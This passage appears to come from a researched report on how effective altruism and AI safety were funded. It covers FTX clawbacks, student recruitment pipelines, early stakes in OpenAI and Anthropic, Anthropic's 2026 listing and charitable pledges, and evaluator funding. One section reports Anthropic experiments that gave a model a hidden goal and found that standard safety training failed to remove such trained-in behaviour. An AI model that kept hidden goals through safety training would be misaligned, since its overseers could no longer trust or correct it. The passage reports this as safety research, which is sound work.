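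The estate had good reason to settle large cases and ignore small ones. Its lawyers told the court that suing many of the smaller recipients would cost more than it was worth. After the deadline passed, one recipient of a small grant decided to donate the whole sum to GiveWell's top charities and to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people.

### Who paid, and who refused

Effective Ventures, the parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism, paid the most of any charity in these cases. It announced that its British and American charities had together paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity paid $4,246,503, according to a Charity Commission statement that Habryka quoted, which leaves $22.54 million for the American one. Most of the American charity's payment related to the Centre and to Longview Philanthropy,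 and another $2.5 million related to the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented high school students.

Effective Ventures probably settled in full because it had no good defence for gifts made so close to the bankruptcy. It promised not to fund the payment with money from donors who had given for other purposes without knowing about the settlement. That promise mattered because few people will donate to a charity if they think a bankruptcy court may take the money.

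In *Funding from FTX* (2022), the Alignment Research Center said that its $1.25 million grant morally, if not legally, belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It therefore set the money aside and later returned it, less legal and administrative costs. The Center acknowledged that the decision was easy because it had spent little of the grant and other supporters were willing to replace it. Stanford University also promised to return about $5.5 million in FTX gifts, most of which had been for pandemic research (Blockworks' *Stanford University to return FTX donations worth $5.5M*).

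Lightcone Infrastructure received about $4 million in grants between March and October 2022, and by the collapse it had spent nearly all of it on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and shared offices. By Lightcone's account, it offered the FTX estate between $700,000 and $900,000, a large part of its assets and more than it had left from the grants. The estate rejected the offer without making a counteroffer and took the claim to court. Lightcone survived, but in its late 2024 appeal for about $3 million, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, it said it needed wider support than in any earlier year.

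The estate's dispute with the Center for AI Safety was at first about information. In October 2023 the estate asked the court for a subpoena to make the Center hand over contracts and details of the at least $6.5 million it had received (Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023)). The estate complained that the Center had rejected its earlier requests, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*. Such a subpoena helps an estate decide whether it has a claim but doesn't require anyone to pay.

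The moral case for returning money became less clear as the estate recovered more. Its managers had expected to repay only part of what customers were owed, but they found missing assets, cryptocurrency prices rose, and they sold FTX's shares in Anthropic for more than $880 million. The Alignment Research Center had said it might reconsider if customers were unexpectedly made whole. However, customers were made whole only in dollars, because the estate valued each account at the prices of 11 November 2022 (Fortune, 2025). A bitcoin was worth $17,000 then and $96,000 in February 2025, so repayment at the old price would buy back less than a fifth of a customer's coins.

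It is doubtful that a charity that repaid an FTX grant could have recovered the money, because the grant was a gift and not a debt. A recipient who returns a payment to a bankrupt company's estate can sometimes claim it back as a creditor, and the FTX estate's plan estimated that general creditors would get back more than they were owed.

### The gap in 2023

Nobody can measure exactly how much funding AI safety lost, because the Future Fund might have grown or shrunk. The fund granted $20 million to AI work in its first four months, which gives a rough lower estimate of $60 million a year. If it had reached its maximum of $1 billion a year and kept the same 15 percent share for AI, it would have given $150 million a year. Open Philanthropy committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024, so FTX could plausibly have supplied between a quarter and nearly half of the two funders' combined spending,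 though the upper figure depends on a fortune that turned out not to exist.

Even the lower estimate may be too high, because the open call had accounted for about a quarter of the AI money and the staff had no plans to repeat it soon.

Within days of the bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy invited people who had lost FTX grants to apply for emergency funding. Its legal staff explained clawbacks to grantees and began compiling a list of lawyers who could help. Tax filings show the change of donor at the Center for AI Safety, which received $9.2 million from Good Ventures in 2023, about 70 percent of the $13 million in grants it received over two years (Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*). Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also supported Lightcone, which gave up its shared offices and moved its events to a campus it had bought in Berkeley.

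Established organisations had other funders who knew them. People whom regrantors had found, and who had no track record a large foundation could check, probably suffered more from the collapse. The fund had made 119 grants of under $50,000, many to students or people changing careers, and no list records how many left the field when their grants were not renewed. Manifund started a much smaller regranting programme in 2023.

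The loss also left AI safety more dependent on Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Before November 2022, an applicant could seek funding from either of two very rich donors, and the Future Fund's staff had set out to find people whom Open Philanthropy had missed.

### What leaders had been told

Complaints about Bankman-Fried began at Alameda, well before the Future Fund existed. In April 2018 four executives confronted him about how he was running the firm. He kept control, and they left along with about half the staff. Many of those who left were effective altruists, so news of the dispute reached the movement's leaders.

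TIME interviewed seven people who knew about the matter, read documents from the period, and reported that people had repeatedly warned effective altruism's leaders, starting in 2018, that Bankman-Fried was unethical, duplicitous and negligent as head of Alameda. At least three people cautioned MacAskill in 2018 and 2019. Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky had also heard concerns. Bankman-Fried sat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism until 2019, and the Centre did not reply when TIME asked why he had left.

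MacAskill told TIME that he hoped to respond more fully after an independent investigation that Effective Ventures had commissioned. Beckstead gave the same reason for not answering detailed questions, and Karnofsky did not respond to TIME's questions. Protos' *FTX-funded charity Effective Ventures agrees to return donations* reported a statement by Zachary Robinson, interim head of the American charity, that the investigation had found no evidence that Effective Ventures' trustees had known Bankman-Fried was committing criminal fraud.

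That finding concerns a different question from the one TIME raised. The people who gave the warnings called him a dishonest and careless manager when FTX was new or did not yet exist, so they could not have known what he would later do with its customers' deposits. Professional investors in FTX did not discover the fraud either. But the movement's leaders did not need proof of a crime to be careful with a donor. They could have asked for independent accounts, kept some distance between him and the movement's public image, or advised people not to leave a job for a grant that had not yet been paid.

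Some university administrators asked for basic paperwork. After the fund launched, the University of California, Irvine, reported that it could not confirm the foundation's tax-exempt status, which state law and its own policy required it to do. An administrator at the University of California, Santa Cruz, asked on the EA Forum for details the university needed to register the foundation as a sponsor, and readers voted the question down.

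## Recruiting people, and the move to AI-specific groups

The FTX Future Fund had been a large donor to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups. In the movement's first years, many members chose to earn to give. From around 2015 the central organisations recommended this less, because billionaires had committed large sums and people able to do the work were harder to find. According to the EA Forum's history, AI safety in particular had a small funding gap and a large need for technical experts.

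### From reading group to job

In 2022, people usually entered AI safety through AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, had created its curriculum in January 2021, so student groups could run it without writing their own. *AI safety university groups* describes students meeting with a facilitator in groups of four to six for 90 minutes a week, after about two and a half hours of reading. They needed no background in computer science. The topics ranged from basic machine learning to existential risk and careers.

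A student who liked the course might go to a retreat or a conference and then ask 80,000 Hours for a call with a careers adviser. The next step was research training. ML4Good (2026) runs camps for about 20 people and looks for applicants who have already taken a first step, such as a university course or one from BlueDot Impact. BlueDot began as reading groups at Cambridge University in 2021 and now teaches free courses online. MATS, a research fellowship, pays trainees and pairs them with experienced researchers. In the winter of 2023–24 it took 63 people and cut pay from $40 to $30 an hour.

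Several of these programmes publish their own figures, in BlueDot Impact's *About us*, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) and a review by 80,000 Hours (2025). For smaller programmes, grant pages such as Good Ventures' *Pivotal Research — Summer Research Fellowship (2024)* (2024) are a better source.

| Stage | Programme | Money | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory courses | BlueDot Impact | $71 million raised by late 2026 | over 10,000 trained |
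| Conferences and groups | Centre for Effective Altruism | $21.8 million spent in 2025 | 66 staff |
| Career advice | 80,000 Hours | $10.4 million spent in 2024 | 1,317 calls in 2024 |
| Summer research | Good Ventures, for Pivotal Research | $395,608 granted in 2024 | not stated |
| Research fellowship | MATS | not stated | about 120 places in summer 2026 |

Most people who apply for advice or training do not receive it. In 2024, 80,000 Hours held about one advice call for every seven applications. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for 120 places. In 2012, 80,000 Hours had less than one full-time employee and spent $60,000, according to its *Financial accounts*.

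### What funders counted

In the autumn of 2020, Open Philanthropy asked about 200 people, most of whom worked on longtermist causes or were interested in them, what had most increased the good they expected to do. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports that organisations got 60 to 70 percent of the credit among the 34 influences the survey listed. Books, blog posts and other writing got 20 to 30 percent, and groups and discussion sites got the rest. When respondents could also credit people they had talked to, about 30 percent of the credit went to those conversations.

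University groups received most of the credit given to groups, and four of them (Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard) received about half. This does not show that funders should spend more at a few famous universities, because Open Philanthropy had invited people whom its staff or advisers already knew and considered promising. The survey therefore missed almost everyone who had lost interest or been put off. Suppose one group introduces 1,000 students to AI risk and ten take it up as a career, while another introduces 20 and five take it up. In a survey of those 15 people, the first group would get more credit, although the second had a far higher success rate.

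A funder can also count highly engaged members, as Moss did when he estimated the movement's size in 2019. This measure favours AI. Jamie E and Moss found that 47 percent of highly engaged members gave top priority only to a longtermist cause, and 13 percent only to a cause that helps people or animals alive now. Among less engaged members, the figures were 26 and 31 percent. A funder who supports groups according to how many highly engaged members they produce therefore mostly rewards them for producing longtermists, whether or not the funder intends to.

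In the 2024 survey of effective altruists, 59 percent of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important in getting them involved, more than named anything else. Between 2023 and mid-2025, the organization spent $4.8 million on paid marketing, mostly social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships. Its newsletter list doubled to more than 560,000 addresses during 2023 and 2024. Its staff then concluded that the advertisements did not attract especially promising people cheaply enough, and cut the marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million.

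### Separate groups for AI

Until 2022, students mostly learned about AI risk through effective altruism groups. *AI safety university groups* counted more than 80 of these worldwide, but only 16 ran substantial AI safety activities. By November 2022, the number running such activities had risen to about 30. Organisers had also begun to use a separate name, because "effective altruism" does not tell computer science students that a group has anything to do with computers.

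Students founded the Harvard AI Safety Team in the spring of 2022. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* describes how a weekly reading group of about 15 students grew into two large organisations that autumn. More than 230 people applied for an introductory course, about 130 enrolled, and about 60 were still attending at the end of the term. Nearly all the facilitators had done research in AI safety, and more than a dozen organisers gave over ten hours a week. The organisers thought it had worked well to present AI safety as an interesting technical problem rather than an ethical duty. They lost more students at MIT, where they had no office and started later.

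In mid-2023 an organiser who had run Stanford's effective altruism group and then helped set up MIT's AI safety group compared the two approaches in *AI safety field building vs EA CB* (community building). At MIT, AI safety programmes drew about five times as many applications as effective altruism programmes for similar publicity. About two dozen winners and top performers from international competitions, along with students who had significant research experience, joined the AI activities, while very few joined the effective altruism ones. The organiser had heard of similar but slightly smaller gaps at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge.

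### Why the change happened

The move to separate groups began before FTX collapsed in early November 2022 and before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The Harvard team was already more than six months old when FTX collapsed, and ChatGPT came out too late to explain the growth that autumn. Both events may have sped up the move.

The best evidence supports a simpler cause, that many students cared about AI and had little interest in the philosophy. The five-to-one ratio at MIT fits this, although one would most expect it at an engineering university, and applications don't show which careers students will choose. Harvard and MIT students liked the material on how networks work inside, but the organisers had left it until the seventh and eighth weeks, after many had dropped out. An organiser at the University of Southern California replied that a good share of that group's members still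 weren't convinced that AI threatened human survival this century. The MIT organiser, however, thought, with low confidence, that the most involved students did ask how they could reduce existential risk as much as possible.

ChatGPT probably enlarged the audience. BlueDot trained 400 people in 2022, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. These figures are at best a rough guide to demand, because they also depend on how many places BlueDot could offer, and it raised $5 million in 2024.

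The evidence that FTX's collapse drove students away is weak. The MIT organiser had expected a large effect, but found that most students saw the collapse as a story about cryptocurrency. The organiser also cited a Rethink Priorities survey in which only 20 percent of people who had heard of effective altruism had heard of FTX. The scandal seems to have mattered more to people choosing where to work. The Centre for Effective Altruism says that the movement's damaged reputation makes some potential recruits nervous, and one candidate was reluctant to apply for anything that would put effective altruism on her CV. Engagement with the Centre's programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, which could reflect the scandal or competition from AI groups.

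Organisers also had a practical reason to prefer the new name, because paid student organisers, rented offices and retreats look less strange in a technical society than in a group that presents itself as a charity.

Open Philanthropy also relabeled its "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" team as one for building capacity to deal with global catastrophic risks. One of the team's later grants was $441,000 to the Global Challenges Project for student workshops on AI and biotechnology, according to Good Ventures.

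### Where the trainees went

BlueDot lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute among its alumni's employers, but gives no placement rate. Its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, said in October 2026 that roughly two to three thousand people work full-time on making AI go well (BlueDot Impact). Even if all of them had taken a BlueDot course, more than 7,000 of the people it has trained would be doing something else. That isn't necessarily a failure, since a free online course costs little per person and some people take it out of curiosity. But the number trained is a very poor measure of how many researchers the money produced.

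*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reported that 78 percent of the alumni who answered a survey were working on AI alignment or control, as employees, interns or independent researchers. The survey had 72 respondents, 46 percent of those who had been through the first four programmes. The share among all these alumni would be about 36 percent if none of those who didn't answer were working in the field, and about 90 percent if all of them were. People who have left the field are probably less likely to reply, so the true share is likely to be below 78 percent.

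Of the trainees who continued their research in a later MATS extension, 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety within five months, and another 22 percent were doing some related work. Alumni have also started organisations. One who went on to found Apollo Research said it would not exist without MATS.

In 2025 MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. The most common answer was better research skills (32 people), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). A CV line or a reference may only help one good candidate beat another for the same job, which matters when judging the programme. MATS is also very selective, so the fair test, as with the 2015 grant competition, would be to compare alumni with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

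Other programmes report smaller numbers. 80,000 Hours knows of 142 people who found jobs or other opportunities through its job board in 2024, across all causes, and thinks the real number could be up to three times higher. Since 2023 it has also drawn up lists of candidates for employers. By mid-2025 it had made 491 lists and knew of 24 hires they had helped bring about, or about one for every 20 lists. The student group at Georgia Tech placed more than 15 members in AI safety roles in 2025–26. Khire, yix and colleagues call that an outlier year in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*.

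### 80,000 Hours chooses AI

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but still advised people on many others. On 20 March 2025 its chief executive announced that it would concentrate on AI (Bowerman 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). He thought AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030 and that too few people were working on the risks. The organisation also wanted to act before governments had settled their laws on AI. It would keep its old articles online, but it would do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI and would do less to build the effective altruism movement. Twelve days later it became independent of its parent charity, Effective Ventures.

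Eight days after Bowerman's announcement, the Centre for Effective Altruism published its own plan, which put promoting the movement's principles above promoting any particular cause (Robinson and Howie (2025), in *Stewardship*). The Centre reports that engagement with its programmes then grew by 20 to 25 percent in 2025, while spending on comparable activities rose by only 0.4 percent. It also revived several university groups, including Stanford's. So the movement's general groups can grow alongside AI groups, though the Centre is measuring its own programmes and was recovering from two years of decline. It is aiming for slower growth of 10 to 15 percent in 2026 so that it can prepare for a larger expansion.

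80,000 Hours also grew, reaching 50 staff by early 2026, according to its *Half-year update*. It planned to publish a new edition of its career guide that May, with two added chapters on AI. Its job board was sending employers more weak candidates than in 2024, but employers were about as satisfied with it as before.

### Objections and replies

Some effective altruists think 80,000 Hours narrowed too early. *80,000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, by a self-described newcomer, accepts that the decision may be justified but objects that the organisation made it without enough openness or outside input. On the EA Forum, untanglerfish asked 80,000 Hours to promise to return to its wider focus if, for example, AI investment fell below a stated sum or AI models missed a stated benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours had said it would look for signs that the plan was going wrong,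 but did not name any.

Since early 2026, 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) has given the date as "within the next decade". 80,000 Hours explains in a note that its staff now think AGI is likelier to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. The later forecast weakens the case for dropping research on everything else, but not the case for working on AI, since a student who starts now would have longer to become useful. 80,000 Hours admits that its shift will leave other causes more neglected, and suggests that new organisations could fill the gap. Those organisations would need years to replace the movement's most common entry point.

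Another objection is that the groups recruit students on contested premises. *AI safety university groups* advised organisers to leave "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" out of their publicity, to seem more mainstream. The course itself covered both openly, and members could take part without being persuaded, as the doubters at the University of Southern California did. Even so, a student deciding whether to give up several hours a week should know what the organisers hope to convince them of. Recruits can be young. On average, Open Philanthropy's respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at 20 and wished they had heard at 16.

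Critics also fear that people who join through AI will never encounter effective altruism's wider ethics. Koehler, replying to one critic on the EA Forum, agreed that there were "some concerning signs" but had also met AI safety people who questioned whether the prevailing plans were best for the world. The MIT organiser had noticed that AI groups put less emphasis on careful truth-seeking. 80,000 Hours says that its values have not changed, and Binksmith, replying to its critics, added that its idea of doing good still includes animals and other non-human beings. Although the staff believe this, a student who finds them through a video about AI may never read the older articles on factory farming.

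The most serious objection is that the pipeline trains people for frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI. It is unclear from MATS's figures how many go there, because its breakdown of 106 alumni lists about 80 percent under frontier labs and 95 percent under AI safety organisations, so the categories must overlap heavily. Some of these people work on safety inside the companies, but others may help to make AI more powerful. The MIT organiser thought that writing and recruiting about AI safety had perhaps already done more to speed up AI than to make it safe. The organiser still favoured more recruiting because so many people were already rushing into the field, and guessed, without a supporting calculation, that it would do good even if it produced ten ordinary researchers who made AI more capable for every one who made it safer.

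80,000 Hours lists AI companies among the places where people can accidentally do a great deal of harm, and says its principles are therefore especially important for people who work at them. An employee who holds those principles can still have little say over what the company builds. Donors are also paying to train staff for companies that could afford to train their own.

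## Investments in AI companies and the money returning from them

Some donors who worried about AI risk also put money into the companies building AI early on. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant, and others bought shares in AI companies. Anthropic's shares have since risen so much that the company, its founders and its staff have pledged many times more to charity than all donors have ever spent on AI safety.

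### The early stakes

Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five colleagues had founded the company after leaving OpenAI. Dustin Moskovitz and the nonprofit Macroscopic also invested, so some of the money was already charitable when it was invested. Cari Tuna told Forbes India that she and Moskovitz had backed OpenAI and Anthropic before it was obvious that either would make money.

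In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. The money was a gift, and neither the couple nor their foundation owns any of the company. In return Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, and Open Philanthropy expected this partnership to do more good than the money. It disclosed on the grant's public page that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei have since married, and he now works at Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). The disclosure was candid, but it also shows that Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, could not judge OpenAI as an outsider would.

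The largest early stake belonged to FTX. Anthropic raised $580 million in April 2022, and about $500 million of it came from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies. After FTX went bankrupt, its estate sold the shares in 2024 in two parts, for about $884 million and about $450 million. That was more than two and a half times what FTX had paid, and FTX's customers needed the cash. But if the estate had kept the shares, even a stake diluted by later investors to 1 percent of Anthropic would have been worth $15 billion when the company listed.

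### Why safety donors bought in

A shareholder or board member can sometimes influence a company that ignores its critics, which was the reasoning behind Karnofsky's board seat. Tallinn has argued that his investments displace money from people who care less about the risks.

Others hoped to put cautious people in charge of a leading company. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* (2023) describes Anthropic's view that safety research requires building advanced models. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, was planning to train a version of Claude, the company's chatbot, to answer helpfully but with a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team would then apply standard safety training and see whether the hidden goal survived. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, warned Hubinger not to assume the result, since the training might remove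 the deception. In a related experiment that Anthropic published in January 2024, standard safety training failed to remove hidden behaviour that researchers had trained into a model.

This is useful evidence about a real danger, and few universities could have produced it with a model as capable as Claude. It is weaker evidence that safety researchers had to found a company, because a government or a donor could in principle have bought access to another company's model, though companies rarely offered outsiders that much access.

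Investors could also hope to make money for charity. This has worked far better than anyone could reasonably have expected in 2021.

These arguments are in tension. If Anthropic would have raised the same money from someone else, Tallinn's investment displaced a careless investor without speeding up AI, but he can't claim credit for a more careful company existing. If Anthropic could not have started without donors like him, he can claim that credit, but he also helped add a competitor to the AI race.

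### The charge that the money sped up AI

Critics within effective altruism say its members helped found or fund the companies now racing to build the systems those members feared. Assessing this criticism starts with how much of the companies' money came from members.

OpenAI has said that it received about $130 million in donations as a nonprofit, so Open Philanthropy's $30 million was a little under a quarter of that. Microsoft then invested $1 billion in 2019. Anthropic depended more heavily on effective altruist funders, since FTX alone supplied about 70 percent of the $704 million it raised in its first two rounds. Those rounds were half a percent of the $141.1 billion the company had raised by June 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the prospectus. Microsoft and Nvidia together committed $15 billion in late 2025, and in April 2026 Google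 committed up to $40 billion more, of which $30 billion depended on milestones (Fortune (2026)).

The movement's money was important to Anthropic's start but trivial to its later growth. Google reportedly invested about $300 million in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT had shown that people wanted such products. By then, Anthropic could probably have found ordinary investors. In 2021 and early 2022 it had no product, and it is less clear that anyone else would have offered half a billion dollars to researchers who talked mainly about safety.

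Anthropic finished an early version of Claude in 2022 and, by its own account, used it for safety research instead of releasing it. *The Atlantic* reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders released ChatGPT after hearing that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If so, the early investment in Anthropic helped to set off the commercial race even though Anthropic had held back its own chatbot. OpenAI already had the underlying model, though, and Google had built chatbots of its own, so a race would very likely have started anyway. The investment most plausibly made it start months earlier, and nobody can show that the difference was years.

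The movement's ideas may have mattered more than its money. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in artificial general intelligence, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing an opponent, but he was in a position to know what influenced OpenAI's founding.

### What influence the donors got

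Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021 because his wife was a founder of Anthropic. Helen Toner of CSET joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman, the chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman was back within five days, and Toner lost her seat. The directors had the legal power to remove him but could not keep him out once the employees and Microsoft opposed the decision. Open Philanthropy's partnership with OpenAI also did not stop the company from becoming one of the most aggressive in the field.

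Ordinary shares in Anthropic give little control. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a company owned by the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote. Holders of ordinary voting stock split the other 49.9 percent. Amazon, with 14.6 percent of the stock, and Google, with 13.4 percent, hold a class of share that has no general vote. A small early investor like Moskovitz could expect little influence over the company through voting.

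People connected to the movement have had more influence through Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of the company's seven directors. Its first trustees, in 2023, included Jason Matheny of RAND, Christiano, and Zachary Robinson of Effective Ventures. Existing trustees choose new ones, so this influence doesn't depend on anyone's investment. Mowshowitz thought the trust now looked like a good governance body but not one concerned with AI safety. He also pointed out that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

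Employees get this power through a special class of share, which the company hands out almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, so those who pledge more have a larger say in those votes.

The investors got leaders who talk openly about catastrophe. Dario Amodei has called on the industry to slow down together and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. But according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will not slow down alone, plans to use AI to speed up its own research, and expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Muehlhauser warned Karnofsky about these incentives in 2012.

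### The listing of November 2026

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each on 19 November 2026, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. It also sold $26 billion of stock privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Broadcom. According to Zinner, Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the two sales, more than 160 times what it raised in its first two rounds. Much of this will probably pay for computing, since about $70.7 billion of its contracts fall due within a year. If the movement's investors sped up AI in 2021, public investors are now doing so on a much larger scale.

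The share price then swung widely. It fell to $73.85 during trading on 25 November, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026), and recovered to close at $106.45 on 30 November. It closed at $121.04 on 3 December, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq start* (2026). The value of a fixed number of shares promised to a charity would have risen by nearly two-thirds in those eight days.

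Most existing shareholders could not sell in those weeks. According to the German market report *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), up to about 1.3 billion shares become tradable in four stages between 15 December 2026 and 2 February 2027. The largest release follows the results for the first quarter of 2027, or comes on 17 May at the latest. Founders and large shareholders must wait up to a year. If many holders sell as soon as they can, the price may fall before charities receive or sell their shares.

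### What Anthropic, its staff and its founders have promised

Anthropic has set aside 5 percent of its shares, nearly 850 million, for what it calls the Public Benefit Fund. The fund is a company that Anthropic owns outright, not an independent charity. It may give money to nonprofits or directly to groups of people, such as those who lose work to automation. Anthropic has barred it from spending on political contributions or lobbying, according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* (2026). The fund's shares have no voting rights.

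The board may also add another 2 percent of the shares to the fund if the company's valuation rises more than 50 percent above the listing price, and it may do so again at later milestones. The next threshold is $124.50 a share, less than 3 percent above the price on 3 December. The fund's first commitment was $200 million to study AI's effect on workers, about 0.25 percent of the value of the fund's shares.

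Anthropic employees can pledge their shares to charities they choose. For every share pledged, the company adds three if the employee has longer service and one if the employee is newer. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* (2026) reports that about half the staff take part. The company reserved more than 550 million shares, roughly 3 percent of its stock, to match pledges made before 30 September. This reserve explains why the match is so large, but other shareholders are paying for it.

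Anthropic's seven founders have made the largest promise, each saying they will give away 80 percent of their stake. KSL, carrying an Associated Press report, valued these pledges at $112 billion in total at the listing price. Earlier in 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer had estimated them at about $38 billion. *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* (2026), published by Dagens PS, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the founders can withdraw them. A legal commitment would have been worth more to charities, because the founders' wealth, families and opinions may change before they give the money away.

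The day after Anthropic's IPO, Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold more than $280 million of shares to the banks handling the listing, according to CNA's *Anthropic shakes off post-IPO slump to surpass debut opening price* (2026). They could give that money away now, but the sales don't show whether they will.

### How TechCrunch reached $156 billion

The technology site TechCrunch added up the fund, the employees' pledges and the match, and its estimate has become the usual headline figure. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* (2026) gives the parts, which assume a share price of about $95:

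- $80 billion in the Public Benefit Fund
- $23 billion pledged by employees
- $53 billion in matching shares from the company

The match is about 2.3 times the employees' pledges. If each pledged share earns either one matching share or three, about two-thirds of the pledged stock must belong to long-serving employees. The charitable money is therefore concentrated among people who joined before the company was famous, who are more likely to have come through the effective altruist or AI safety communities.

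The sum moves with the share price. The table applies other prices to TechCrunch's figures, in billions of dollars.

| Share price | Fund | Employees | Match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $73.85 (lowest, 25 November) | 62 | 18 | 41 | 121 |
| $83 (listing price) | 70 | 20 | 46 | 136 |
| $95 (TechCrunch's assumption) | 80 | 23 | 53 | 156 |
| $121.04 (close, 3 December) | 102 | 29 | 68 | 199 |

The founders have promised $112 billion, so most of that must be in addition to the employees' $23 billion. Anthropic has said that roughly 20 percent of its shares will go to the public good in total, which would be about $300 billion at the listing price.

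Charities can spend very little of this money. An employee's pledge has to last until the employee can transfer the shares. Some employees will transfer them to a donor-advised fund. They can count that as a gift, and usually take the tax deduction, but American law sets no deadline for the fund to pay a working charity. The charity may then take years to spend what it gets. Anthropic's gift of $50 million to the city of San Francisco in November is one of the few sums to have left the company, and it did not come from the Public Benefit Fund.

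American private foundations must generally pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year. At that rate, $156 billion would provide roughly $7.8 billion a year, more than four times the $1.8 billion that all funders expected to spend on AI safety in 2026. Much of the $7.8 billion will go to other causes, but TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that effective altruist groups and AI safety research will receive substantial funding.

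Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens, told Transformer that even if AI shares crashed, nobody could claw back gifts of stock that employees had honestly earned, which also sets this money apart from FTX's. Charities would still suffer if they had hired staff based on pledges that then shrank. GiveDirectly is preparing for more donations by building a supply chain for the $15 phones its recipients need, which should be useful even if donations don't increase.

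### The OpenAI Foundation

The nonprofit that received Open Philanthropy's grant holds OpenAI's charitable money. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and took about 26 percent of the for-profit company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. New investment has since reduced that percentage. The foundation promised $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but set no deadline.

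Open Philanthropy had supplied a little under a quarter of the donations to OpenAI's nonprofit. If donors owned the nonprofit in proportion to their gifts, Open Philanthropy's share of its 2025 stake in the company would have been worth about $30 billion, a thousand times what it gave. This is only an illustration, because most of the value came from later investors and the staff. The grant has still produced a very large return for charity, but Open Philanthropy has no claim on the money.

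The OpenAI Foundation also appoints the company's directors, which makes it responsible for OpenAI's success, so it cannot be relied on to fund the company's harshest critics. Its stake is hard to turn into cash because OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded, and CNA relayed a report in December that the company was struggling to raise $20 billion.

Stan reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies go public, an amount he compared to four or five Gates Foundations. Nan Ransohoff of Stripe estimated at least $37 billion. TechCrunch's sum, the founders' pledges and the OpenAI Foundation's stake come to about $400 billion. For Berger's forecast to hold, donors would have to give away about 10 percent of that each year, twice the usual foundation rate, or a good deal of money would have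 to come from other AI companies. Some philanthropists expect AI donors to give quickly because they believe the next few years matter most.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the best known of the nonprofits that check frontier models from outside the companies that build them. In September 2026 Anthropic agreed to give it eight weeks' access to employees and internal transcripts. Days after Amodei proposed such arrangements for the whole industry, the Substack writer Kevin Bass accused METR of a conflict of interest. His post drew nearly five million views.

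Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* (2026) describes Bass's argument. Moskovitz owned a stake in Anthropic. Bass said that this stake helps to fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR, and that METR then writes favourable safety reviews that raise the stake's value. He also said that Coefficient Giving pays for alarming journalism about AI through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, and he asked Congress to investigate. Protos did not check his claims.

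Moskovitz and Tuna owned Anthropic shares worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025. Forbes later estimated that the stake was at most 0.8 percent of the company, which could have been worth more than $7 billion by May 2026. Coefficient Giving lists $3.7 million in grants to Tarbell. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient Giving supplied most of its funding as of 2025 but denies that donors control its reporting.

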